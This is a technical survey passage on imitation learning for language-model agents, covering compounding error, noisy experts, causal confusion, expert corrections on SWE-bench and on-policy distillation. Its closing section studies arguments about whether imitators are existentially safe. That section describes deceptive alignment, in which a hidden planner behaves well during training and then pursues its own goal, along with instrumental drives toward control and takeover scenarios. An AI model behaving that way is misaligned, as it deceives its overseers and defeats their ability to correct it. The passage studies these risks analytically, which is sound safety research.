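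This is consistent with the worked example, since a learner with an error rate of 0.001 still loses 107 steps in 500 if its mistakes are permanent. But a 500-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one. If the same policy handles every step, training on the same number of demonstrations can therefore reduce the error rate to about a tenth of what it would be with 50-step demonstrations. At an error rate of 0.0001, the learner loses about 12 steps in 500, or about 2.5% of the task, the same share it loses over 50 steps at 0.001.

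The result's main conditions include realizability, which means that the learner could in principle represent the expert's policy exactly. The range of the total reward, $R$, must also not grow with the horizon, $T$, as when a task earns 1 point for success and 0 for failure. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, which is still much slower than quadratic growth.

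The remaining condition is that the steps share parameters. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, each covering the whole task. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so with 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$ the first bound is about 0.02. If the learner could instead choose a separate one of the million policies for each of 500 steps, the logarithm would be 500 times larger and the bound would be about 7, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Even with shared parameters, longer tasks may need a richer set of policies, so the bound can still depend on the horizon through $|\Pi|$. The claim is therefore only that cloning can avoid an *explicit* dependence on horizon.

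Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. They supported the theory with experiments on standard reinforcement-learning tasks and on generating text token by token. In simulated control tasks with a fixed number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

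### Experts who make mistakes

In practice, on-policy distillation often beats supervised fine-tuning, though it should bring no advantage if behaviour cloning is already optimal. A lack of realizability, meaning that the learner can't reproduce the expert's policy, can explain some of this. For example, a small model may be unable to represent a large teacher's policy, and a human demonstrator may see things that a robot can't. However, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage also appears when teacher and learner have the same architecture, and suggests that the expert's own mistakes are the reason.

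In their model there is a clean expert $\pi^*$, whose results the learner should match, but the learner only ever gets data from a noisy version:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

At each step, the noisy expert has probability $1-\eta$ of acting as the clean expert would, and otherwise draws an action from the noise distribution $\nu$. Offline learning uses a fixed set of the noisy expert's trajectories. In online learning, the learner acts and then asks the noisy expert what it would have done in each situation the learner encountered.

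For offline methods, the bound on the distance from the clean expert and the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy both contain the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of steps in which the expert errs and $T$ is the number of steps in the task. If the expert errs in 1% of steps, the factor is 1.7 for a 50-step task and about 155 for a 500-step task. If it errs in 5% of steps, the factor is about 14 for 50 steps and 150 billion for 500. Sriraman and colleagues also constructed tasks with only three possible actions in which every offline method needs exponentially many demonstrations, even when the learner knows the exact form of the noise. These are worst cases, and an environment where mistakes do little damage could be much easier.

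An expert's error can affect the rest of a recorded demonstration. With an error rate of 5% per step, only about 8% of 50-step demonstrations contain no errors, and practically no 500-step demonstrations do. The recordings may therefore contain very few examples of the late stages of a task that has gone well so far. In online training, the learner can reach those stages itself and ask the expert what to do. A wrong answer then spoils only one training example, because the next situation depends on what the learner did. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds their online method needs grows at most with the square of the task's length, and in some cases doesn't depend on the length at all.

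They tested this with two small experiments. In the first, a small language model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate sums. The expert was a trained model with nearly perfect accuracy. With this expert, the small model learned fastest through supervised fine-tuning, as the older theory predicts. They then gave the expert a 20% chance of error at each token and made everything after its first error random. The small model now learned nothing through supervised fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, but it reached perfect accuracy with the new method.

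Standard on-policy distillation fails even though it is online, like the new method. It samples the learner's tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a learner that has picked up some of the expert's noise goes off course. The new method always takes the learner's most probable token, which filters out much of that noise.

In the second experiment, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters learned to solve school mathematics problems from a one-billion-parameter teacher. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, which evens out the probabilities of different tokens. This cut its accuracy from 60% to zero. All the online methods beat supervised fine-tuning with the ordinary teacher, but only one of the two versions of the new method learned anything useful from the noisy one. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments are small and the noise idealised.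 A teacher that gets every problem wrong is also an extreme test.

### Which assumptions fit language-model agents

Shared parameters are the easiest assumption to accept, because the same network chooses every action a language-model agent takes. Normalised reward also fits pass-or-fail benchmarks such as OSWorld, but it fits less well when users care about what happens during the task. An agent that replies to 500 customers can mislead any of them, so the possible harm grows with the number of replies, however the developers score the session.

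Realizability is doubtful when the experts are people, because a model can't learn to reproduce choices that depended on information it doesn't have, such as the pages that WebGPT's demonstrators remembered. Realizability is much closer to holding when the expert is a teacher model that has the same architecture as the learner and reads the same text. Experts' choices also vary, since there are many good ways to word a message or order a list of searches. When they vary, the guarantee on reward depends on the square root of $D$, so halving the bound on the shortfall takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

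Human demonstrations contain mistakes. OpenCUA excluded the annotators' wrong actions from training. This removes the wrong labels but not the detours that followed, so the recordings may still include too few examples of the late stages of a task done well. But the detours also show people recovering from mistakes, which an agent that makes its own mistakes needs to learn.

Independent noise at each step is a less convincing model of human error, because an annotator who doesn't know a keyboard shortcut will miss it every time. When the learner doesn't know the noise in advance, Sriraman and colleagues can guarantee success only if the noise-free expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the right action remains more probable than any single wrong one. If no wrong action has more than probability $\rho$ under the noise, the second condition requires $1-\eta > \eta\rho$. A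 travel agent who steers most of her customers to hotels that pay her a commission doesn't meet this condition. A learner that saw only her answers would conclude that those hotels were the right choice, and asking her more often would only reinforce that conclusion.

Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on the action. It can correct a draft email, but it can't take back one that it has sent. Payments and file deletions may be just as permanent. Developers can therefore reduce compounding error without improving the learner. They can lower $u$ by requiring confirmation before the few actions that the agent can't undo, or by keeping backups. For a long task, that may be easier than cutting the error rate by a factor of ten.

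### Learning the wrong cue

Compounding error begins with a mistake that may be rare and accidental. A learner can also fail as soon as it acts for itself because it has learned the wrong rule, even if it fits the demonstrations very well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two models that learn to drive from images. One model sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both fit the demonstrations well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

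Suppose, for example, that the human driver brakes for 20 steps in a row in every 200. The light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous step, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when the driver starts braking and when they stop. That is two errors in 200 steps, or 99% accuracy. But when the learner drives, the light is off at the start, so the learner doesn't brake. This keeps the light off, so the learner never brakes.

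de Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the learner could see. In the games, the extra information was a small symbol on the screen. Learners without it approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Learners with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In *Pong*, the learner with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better on demonstrations it hadn't trained on, yet it scored fewer points when it played.

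The same thing may happen when nobody adds a misleading cue on purpose. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an experiment in which a different Wang and colleagues trained two models to drive in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one with a history of the car's past positions and one without.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
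| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The model with history predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. de Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. However, the spread in the collision figures is wide, and the comparison doesn't directly show which cue the model was using. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most likely cue, the expert's previous action. It describes a "copycat problem" in which a learner with access to history repeats that action because consecutive actions are usually similar.

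The log-loss theorem doesn't rule this out for a realistic amount of data. The brake-light rule makes an error whenever the driver starts to brake, and the log loss is large if the learner gave braking almost no probability. With enough demonstrations, a learner that can represent the right rule should eventually learn it instead. But these moments are a small part of the data, which fits the finding that some of the confused learners needed many more demonstrations.

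Acting in the environment exposes the wrong rule much faster. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can use any subset of the available cues, then find the right subset by either running the different versions and comparing their rewards or asking the expert about situations where the versions disagree. They report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Other remedies use different information about the causes of the expert's behaviour. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to work out which cues to hide, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human expert was looking.

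Language-model agents usually see their own past actions as text, so the copycat's cue, the previous action, is always available. Suppose the travel agent tends to run several searches in a row. One search then predicts another quite well, and a learner that relies on this may keep searching long after it has found a suitable flight. Hiding the history would remove the cue, but the learner needs that history to know which flights it has already seen. A test on unseen demonstrations could easily miss the problem, because the travel agent in those demonstrations always stops searching at the right moment and the learner only has to continue from there.

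## Software agents corrected by an expert partway through

A language-model agent may need 80 turns of searching, reading, editing and testing to fix a bug in a large program, and DAgger would have an expert judge every turn. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler method in which the learner starts the task and an expert, here a stronger language model, takes over partway through and finishes it.

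### How a correction is made

The main learner was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Lauffer and colleagues first trained it on 2,000 demonstrations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it was already a fair copy of the expert, which was Claude again. Each practice problem came with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. The procedure for each problem is:

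1. Software picks a turn at random between 0 and 30, with every turn equally likely.
2. The learner works on the bug until that turn.
3. Claude takes over and continues until it submits a fix or runs out of turns. Software first rewrites the history in the format Claude expects, but nothing tells Claude that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Software runs the unit tests and discards the attempt if any of them fail. It also discards attempts that the learner finished before Claude could take over.
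5. It discards repetitive attempts, meaning those with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.
6. The learner trains on Claude's turns in the remaining attempts. Its own turns stay in the history it reads, but it doesn't train to reproduce them.

If Claude takes over at turn $k$, $h_t$ is the history before turn $t$, and $a_t$ is Claude's reasoning and action at that turn, the loss for one attempt is

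$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \ge k} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

This is the behaviour cloning loss without the terms for the first turns. Those turns are still part of every history $h_t$, so the learner practises continuing from situations its own actions led to.

Here, the expert finishes the job, so unit tests can check the result, whereas with DAgger nobody finds out whether the expert's suggested action would have led to a working fix. The expert also has to process a new history only once per attempt. But the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, and the learner's turns become out of date as it improves. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that repeating the procedure in several rounds could help keep the turns current.

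In one attempt in the training data, the learner tried to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Users can tell yamllint to ignore certain files, but it rejected the instruction when they wrote it as a list. The learner found the right file, `config.py`, with its second search, then spent most of its 29 turns reading and rereading passages in that file and two others, usually 50 lines at a time. It displayed the faulty lines at least twice without recognising the problem. Claude took over, read two more passages, and saw that the code accepted only a string. It wrote a short script that reproduced the error, changed the code, and kept testing until the script and the project's own tests passed.

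Claude's own demonstrations would rarely include such a long and fruitless search. The repetition filter as described should have removed this attempt, because the learner issued more than 20 file-reading commands in a row. The filter may have counted repetitions more narrowly.

### Measuring how far a copy drifts

Lauffer and colleagues also measured whether cloned agents drift away from their expert. They chose 10 bug-fixing problems at random and generated 50 attempts per model from Claude and two models trained to clone it, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, to convert the history at each turn into 4,096 numbers.

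For each turn, the researchers took groups of ten embeddings and fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each group. They then calculated the Fréchet distance between the learner's groups and the expert's, and averaged the results. In its squared form, this distance is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_L-\mu_E \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_L+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_L\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\mu_E$ are the average embeddings of the learner's and the expert's histories, and $\Sigma_L$ and $\Sigma_E$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the embeddings spread out. The first term is large when the average histories differ, and the second when one model's attempts vary in a different way from the other's.

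The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising steadily, even though both learners had trained to imitate Claude. Lauffer adds in a blog post about the work, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, that the larger learner drifted about as much as the smaller one. Claude's attempts stayed close to one another by the same measure, so the rise doesn't come just from attempts spreading out over time.

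This is good evidence of distribution shift, but it doesn't show how much harm the shift does. An agent that fixes the bug by a different but equally sensible route also moves away from the expert. Ten embeddings give only a rough estimate of a distribution in 4,096 dimensions. At late turns, the comparison covers only the attempts still running, which may be the ones where the agent is struggling.

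### How much the corrections helped

Lauffer and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, with unit tests to check whether each fix works. Claude's takeovers on 2,308 practice problems led to a working fix 62.3% of the time, and about 1,200 corrections remained after filtering. They used 961 of these in their main mixtures. All the rows below start from the learner already trained on 2,000 demonstrations.

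| Further training | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 156 |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% | 180 |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% | 195 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% | 200 |
| With corrections, but no repetition filter | 36.4% | 182 |
| With corrections, but also training on the learner's own turns | 31.8% | 159 |

The paper's headline figure, a 13% relative improvement over ordinary imitation, compares the 39.0% in the third row with the result for an agent trained on 2,000 demonstrations, which solved 23 fewer problems. The agent trained on the best mixture solved 20 more problems than the one trained on 3,000 demonstrations.

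How strong the evidence from a 20-problem gap is depends on how many problems only one of the two agents solved, which can't be determined from the overall scores. If there were 100 such problems, split 60 to 40, two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. If there were 150, it would be about 12%. Results could also vary if the same model were trained again. Corrections also beat plain imitation in the experiments with a 7-billion-parameter learner, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

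The test setup affects scores about as much as the corrections do. Lauffer and colleagues reran an existing 32-billion-parameter agent whose developers had reported 40.2%, and it scored 36.4%. That is reassuringly close to the 36.0% for the learner in the second row of the table, since both had trained on about 5,000 Claude demonstrations. However, comparing the 40.0% with scores from other papers would be a mistake.

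The benchmark has serious flaws. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws distort absolute scores more than they distort the comparison in the table, where every agent started from the same model and was scored on the same tests. But they leave fewer problems that can separate a good agent from a slightly better one.

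The last two rows of the table show the effect of the repetition filter. It removed only 45 corrections (3.6%), all of which had passed the unit tests, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points. An agent can fix some easy bugs even after repeating itself unproductively, and an agent trained on such an attempt learns to do the same. Testing the outcome therefore can't guarantee that the behaviour leading to it is worth copying.

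Training the 32-billion-parameter learner on its own turns removed almost all of the gain, although doing so made no difference to the smaller learner. The larger learner also got much worse when it trained only on its own successful attempts, a method called rejection sampling fine-tuning. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a similar result in a simpler setting. The company's researchers trained a model on its own answers, which should change nothing on average, but the model got worse at following instructions. They suggest that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so training on it changes the model a little, and the next batch then comes from an earlier version of the model.

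Lauffer and colleagues also tested when the expert should step in. They trained three agents on equal numbers of corrections, one with takeovers at turns 0–6, one at turns 7–15 and one at turns 16–30. The agents solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems. The researchers conclude that later takeovers help more, but the best and worst agents differ by only eight problems, and the agent trained on the earliest takeovers did no better than the learner did before any further training.

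Handing over more than once per attempt may work better. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose whether the learner or the teacher would act at each turn, choosing the teacher less often as training went on. The learner always trained on what the teacher would have done, even at turns where its own action was carried out. With this method, learners of 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than with on-policy distillation. A version with a single handover, close to that of Lauffer and colleagues, beat plain imitation and reinforcement learning but did about as well as on-policy distillation.

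### Scoring the learner instead of taking over

In on-policy distillation, the teacher never acts. It only calculates how probable it would have been to write each of the learner's tokens itself. Thinking Machines uses the difference between the two models' log-probabilities as a reward:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the reward is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. If the teacher gives it 0.50, the reward is only about −0.2. Averaged over the learner's output, the penalty is the KL divergence of the learner from the teacher, so it reaches zero when the two behave identically.

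On-policy distillation gives the model a reward for every token, rather than one for the whole answer as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training to imitate 400,000 worked examples. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. Extrapolating from its results, Thinking Machines estimates that imitation alone would have needed about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%.

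They also used the method to repair behaviour that other training had damaged. Training an assistant on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from an earlier version of the assistant brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the score on the company questions to 41%. For a developer who wants to add a skill without losing good behaviour, this may be more useful than the mathematics result.

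The teacher scores each token given all the tokens before it, so it can penalise an error without penalising its consequences. In one example, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because they melt. The learner treated the question as an arithmetic problem. The teacher penalised the phrases that began this reasoning but not the wrong final number, which followed predictably from the earlier text.

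Thinking Machines tested its method on mathematics and chat. When the learner is an agent, each action changes what it sees next, and the method can fail. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small learners on ALFWorld, the text-based benchmark of household tasks. For learners of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the KL divergence rose during training instead of falling, and success dropped to almost zero. Within a single attempt, the teacher assigned lower probability to the learner's output with each turn.

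The learner may be too weak to imitate the teacher, or it may reach situations so strange that the teacher's own judgment becomes unreliable. TCOD doesn't separate these causes, since errors build up either way. But the second would affect any method that puts the teacher in situations the learner has reached. Claude also had to continue from a history it would not have produced, although there unit tests could reject a bad continuation.

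TCOD's remedy is to keep the learner's part short at first. It comes in two versions:

- **From the front.** The learner takes only the first $k$ turns of a task. With the main settings, $k$ starts at 1 and grows by one every two training steps, so the learner takes 11 turns at step 20.
- **From the back.** Software replays the start of one of the teacher's successful attempts, and the learner takes the last $k$ turns. As $k$ grows, the learner starts earlier, until it does the whole task. This reverses the order used by Lauffer and colleagues, in which the learner starts and the expert finishes.

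The gains depended heavily on the learner. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter learner went from 0.2% to between 18% and 19%, while its teacher scored 30.3%. A 4-billion-parameter learner was already at 27.6%, and TCOD added between 0.3 and 1.9 points. With a teacher specially trained for ALFWorld, learners of 3 and 7 billion parameters gained between about 7 and 16 points on familiar kinds of room.

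Wang and colleagues also say that a learner can surpass its teacher. They compared the two on 121 hard tasks from the training set, chosen because the teacher had failed them in ten tries. The teacher succeeded 6.6% of the time on these tasks, a learner trained with ordinary on-policy distillation 13.2%, and the best learner 20.7%. The teacher's lower score is less impressive evidence than it sounds, because the tasks were selected for its failures.

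### Correcting only the first mistake

SCoRe requires less work from the teacher. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this method on mathematics and research questions in *From Correction to Mastery*. The learner first trains on a small set of the teacher's demonstrations, then attempts a new problem on its own. If the final answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest mistaken step and rewrites only that step. The learner continues from there, and the teacher steps in again if it makes another mistake, up to five times. Most problems needed only one correction.

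The learner trains on the corrected attempts, then moves on to reinforcement learning. Each practice run starts just before the original mistake, which leaves fewer steps where the learner could go wrong. A correct final answer earns the largest reward. If the answer is still wrong, the learner gets a smaller reward for matching the teacher's correction, and an even smaller one for avoiding its original mistake. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *ATOD* that small agents need both fast imitation and improvement driven by reward.

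On eight benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 42.5 points after plain imitation, 45.8 after training on corrected attempts, and 50.8 after the reinforcement learning. Its 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 51.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 48.4 without any corrections, so it achieved more than half of the gain over plain imitation.

In SCoRe, the learner trains successfully on corrected attempts that consist mostly of its own steps. Lauffer and colleagues found that training on the learner's own steps ruined their larger learner. One possible reason is that SCoRe's teacher has removed the mistakes it could find, whereas in Lauffer and colleagues' work the steps before Claude takes over include all of the learner's mistakes. SCoRe's tasks are also much shorter, with a limit of eight steps compared with dozens of turns in bug-fixing. Nobody has tested which difference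 matters. Finding the first mistake in a long attempt may be hard even for a strong teacher.

### What a learner gets from copying a model

A model trained to imitate a stronger one can learn its style without gaining its knowledge or skills. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. One model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same confident overview, list and summary as ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong.

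Copying a narrow skill worked much better. When the researchers trained a model on 6,000 factual questions and answers ChatGPT had generated in the style of one particular test, its accuracy on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Later results also make the title look too pessimistic. Thinking Machines' learner reached 60% on competition mathematics by imitating 400,000 worked examples, which a change of style alone could not have achieved. The paper's warning about evaluation still seems to hold, because people who judge answers by how they read can miss a large gap in accuracy.

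Bug-fixing has an objective test, so the gains Lauffer and colleagues report can't come from style alone. The learner picks up useful working habits from Claude, such as reproducing an error before changing any code. It also picks up how much code Claude tends to change and how Claude describes its work to the user. The unit tests don't check these last two behaviors, which depend instead on how Anthropic trained Claude.

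A higher score may not mean that an agent follows the request more closely. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed attempts by cause. Their percentages imply that the agent trained on 3,000 demonstrations submitted about 60 wrong fixes because it hadn't followed the instructions. The agent trained on equal numbers of corrections and demonstrations solved more problems overall but had about 80 such failures. GPT-5 alone assigned a single cause to each failure, so the difference may partly reflect how it distinguished not following instructions from simply getting the solution wrong. Both kinds of training cut endless loops from about 40 attempts to about 28, so the corrections didn't reduce them any further.

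### If people gave the corrections

Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension, and the first obstacle to using them is time. If a programmer needed half an hour to read what the learner had done and finish the task, 2,308 attempts would take about 1,150 hours, nearly as long as WebGPT's demonstrations took. If people succeeded as often as Claude did, more than a third of those attempts might fail the unit tests.

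SCoRe's approach would suit people better, since they would only have to point out the first mistake and rewrite one step. On-policy distillation in its present form would not work, because a person can't give a probability for each token. People's corrections would also lack the written reasoning that Claude produces at every turn, so someone would have to collect it from them or, as in OpenCUA, have a model invent it.

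The timing of takeovers would probably change too. Lauffer suggests switching when the learner gets off track instead of at random, and a person watching the agent would naturally do this. It would be safer outside a test environment, where a supervisor shouldn't wait for a randomly chosen turn to stop a travel assistant from paying for the wrong ticket. But the learner would then get no corrections for mistakes its supervisor failed to notice, while random takeovers happen whether or not anyone notices a mistake.

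The main benefit would be that a person could object to things no test measures, such as a fix that works but makes the code harder to maintain. Developers would also have to change the filter to keep that benefit. In the yamllint case, a careful programmer might have stopped to ask whether the pattern `/bin/` should cover every folder of that name or only the one at the top level. That attempt would fail the unit tests because it would end with a question instead of a fix, so the filter would discard it before the learner could train on it.

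## The argument that a faithful imitator of people is safe

The failures described so far would cost someone a flight or a bug fix. Some researchers fear a far worse one, in which an AI system takes control away from people and humanity dies out. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced learner would probably not do this if its developers had trained it only to imitate people. Their argument runs as follows:

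1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, they would be very unlikely to accept human extinction.
3. A learner that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. Training a learner to imitate people pushes it towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a person's, and an advanced learner will get close.
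5. An advanced imitator of people would therefore very likely not cause human extinction.

A learner could copy fraud or bullying and still be "existentially safe" in this sense. The argument covers only learners that copy people, so it doesn't apply to the bug-fixing agents that copied Claude.

Step 1 is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody has ever had the power to take over the world, so history only shows what people do without it. An imitator running as a million fast copies would have options that no person has had. For such a system, the argument rests mostly on step 2.

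Foster, Block and Misra's bound on $D$, the squared Hellinger distance between learner and expert, gives a way to put numbers on step 4. If people never do a certain thing and the learner does it with probability $p$ per task, the definition of $D$ implies

$$p \le 1-(1-D)^2 \le 2D.$$

With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound on $D$ is about 0.02, so $p$ is at most about 4%. Getting $p$ below one in a million would take roughly 37 million demonstrations, ignoring constant factors. The bound holds only for tasks like those in the demonstrations. A learner could satisfy it and still behave quite differently in situations that were not in its training, and several of the objections depend on this.

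### Copying how people plan

People plan, so a learner that predicts their decisions well may have to learn some form of planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that it will learn a close but inexact version. People plan only a limited time ahead, and beyond some point more success is worth little to them. The learner might infer the same planning process without those limits. It would then be likely to develop instrumental goals, such as getting money or control, which help with almost any other goal.

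For example, the travel agent spends twenty minutes looking for a cheap flight and then books the best one she found. A learner that picked up the aim of finding the cheapest flight but not her sense of when to stop might search all night or try to break into the airline's pricing system.

Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. He noted that a rough copy may be good enough and that developers could choose models that cannot plan in this way.

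Cohen and Hutter discuss a stronger objection, that the learner might find "do X optimally" a simpler description of the data than "do X as a person would". They reply that no person has ever done X optimally in the sense of first seizing control of the world to make sure of it. Even very thorough people, such as chip designers, are easy to tell apart from a planner that would do this. The learner also has to account for all of its data with one model, and a model that predicted human choices in most situations but optimal ones in a few would be oddly complicated.

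The strength of this reply depends on how often the two kinds of planning lead to different actions in the data. Suppose a model without the human limits is 20 bits shorter to describe than one with them. Suppose also that in one decision out of a thousand, the shorter model gives the recorded action half the probability that the human-like model does, and so loses one bit. Its advantage would be gone after about 20,000 decisions, and AgentNet contains about 420,000. But if the two models would act differently only in situations that nobody recorded, more recordings of the usual kind would not help tell them apart.

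Krueger's own version assumes only that the imitator is an imperfect copy, not that it plans optimally. Cohen and Hutter answer that if a slightly different model fits the data better, an advanced learner will probably find it. That seems right for an ideal learner with plenty of data, but real learners can do worse, as the driving model did when it braked in response to the dashboard light.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a related concern in 2023. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, a learner that can simulate people planning how to reach a goal must contain a part that can plan, and that part may discover that controlling people is the best way to reach its own goal. They reply that such a subroutine needs to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what the actions do, and that it then returns a plan. If it works out which emails someone would send to get computers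 manufactured, no computers are made unless something sends the emails. Predicting people gives the learner no reason to use the subroutine to plan how to control its own machine.

That is a good answer for a system that only makes predictions, but developers give a language-model agent tools that let it act, for example by sending emails. If the agent imitates people well, the plans it carries out should still resemble a person's, so its safety again depends on how well it imitates them.

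### A goal hidden during training

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described how a network might behave well throughout training and then change, which they called deceptive alignment. They wrote about reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter adapted the argument to imitation to answer it. In the adapted version, two different networks could fit the demonstrations equally well. One predicts what a person would do and does it. The other contains a planner with its own goal, which predicts that training will alter it if it acts unlike a person. It therefore selects the human-like action every time, until training is over and it can pursue its goal.

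Cohen and Hutter doubt that the planner would learn this. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that later outputs will affect the outside world. The network uses the planner only to help predict a human action, and that job ends when the computation ends. A planner that regarded the computation as its whole world would do the job just as well with fewer assumptions.

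Cohen and Hutter use much the same point against an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008. He suggested that predicting well requires decisions about what to think about, that these decisions serve the goal of accuracy, and that the part of the predictor making them might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have seen its choices affect only the calculation. To consider taking over the world, it would need a more complicated theory, in which its choices also affect the world outside the calculation, and nothing it had observed would favour that theory.

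This fits a model that predicts single actions from a fixed set of records. But a language-model agent receives the results of its tool calls, which are evidence that its outputs affect things outside the computation. With on-policy corrections, such evidence appears in the training data too. Language models are also trained on text about how companies train and deploy language models. These conditions make it easier for a model to acquire the beliefs that Cohen and Hutter consider unlikely, although having those beliefs doesn't give it a hidden goal.

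Their other reply is that training should remove the planner. The deceptive network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do, since it has to produce that action. During training, the planner only approves the result. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting unusual cases. The planner could not prevent this, because it can only approve or not approve, while training adjusts a very large number of parameters at once.

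If the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to fade more gradually. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music and then trains only on pictures. It gets worse at recognising music as the shared parameters adapt to pictures.

They don't consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on how future networks are built. It also shows which way training pushes but not how strongly, so a planner that reduces the network's accuracy only slightly might last until training stops. On the other hand, Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and Cohen and Hutter point out that they gave no reason to think training would favour the deceptive network over the honest one.

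### Beings inside a hypothesis

The strangest objection concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that no computer could fully carry out. It starts with every possible program and gives each one a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. These starting weights are called the universal prior. It then drops any program whose output doesn't match the data so far.

Christiano argued in 2016 that some of the surviving programs could be dangerous. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later account of his argument, explains that a very short program can describe a universe with simple laws, and that intelligent beings may develop in it and spread. They might work out that a predictor in another universe is testing programs like theirs against its data. They could arrange for their program to output exactly that data, such as a record of human behaviour on Earth. The predictor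 would come to rely on the program, and at an important moment the beings could insert a false prediction to serve their own interests. An imitator acts on its predictions, so it would take the action the beings had chosen.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are an unnecessary complication. To match the data, the beings would have to pick Earth from all the worlds worth influencing. A program that picked a world from the same list directly, without the beings, would be shorter and so get more weight. Specifying where on Earth the data come from takes the same amount of information either way. They add that if the explanation with beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives too.

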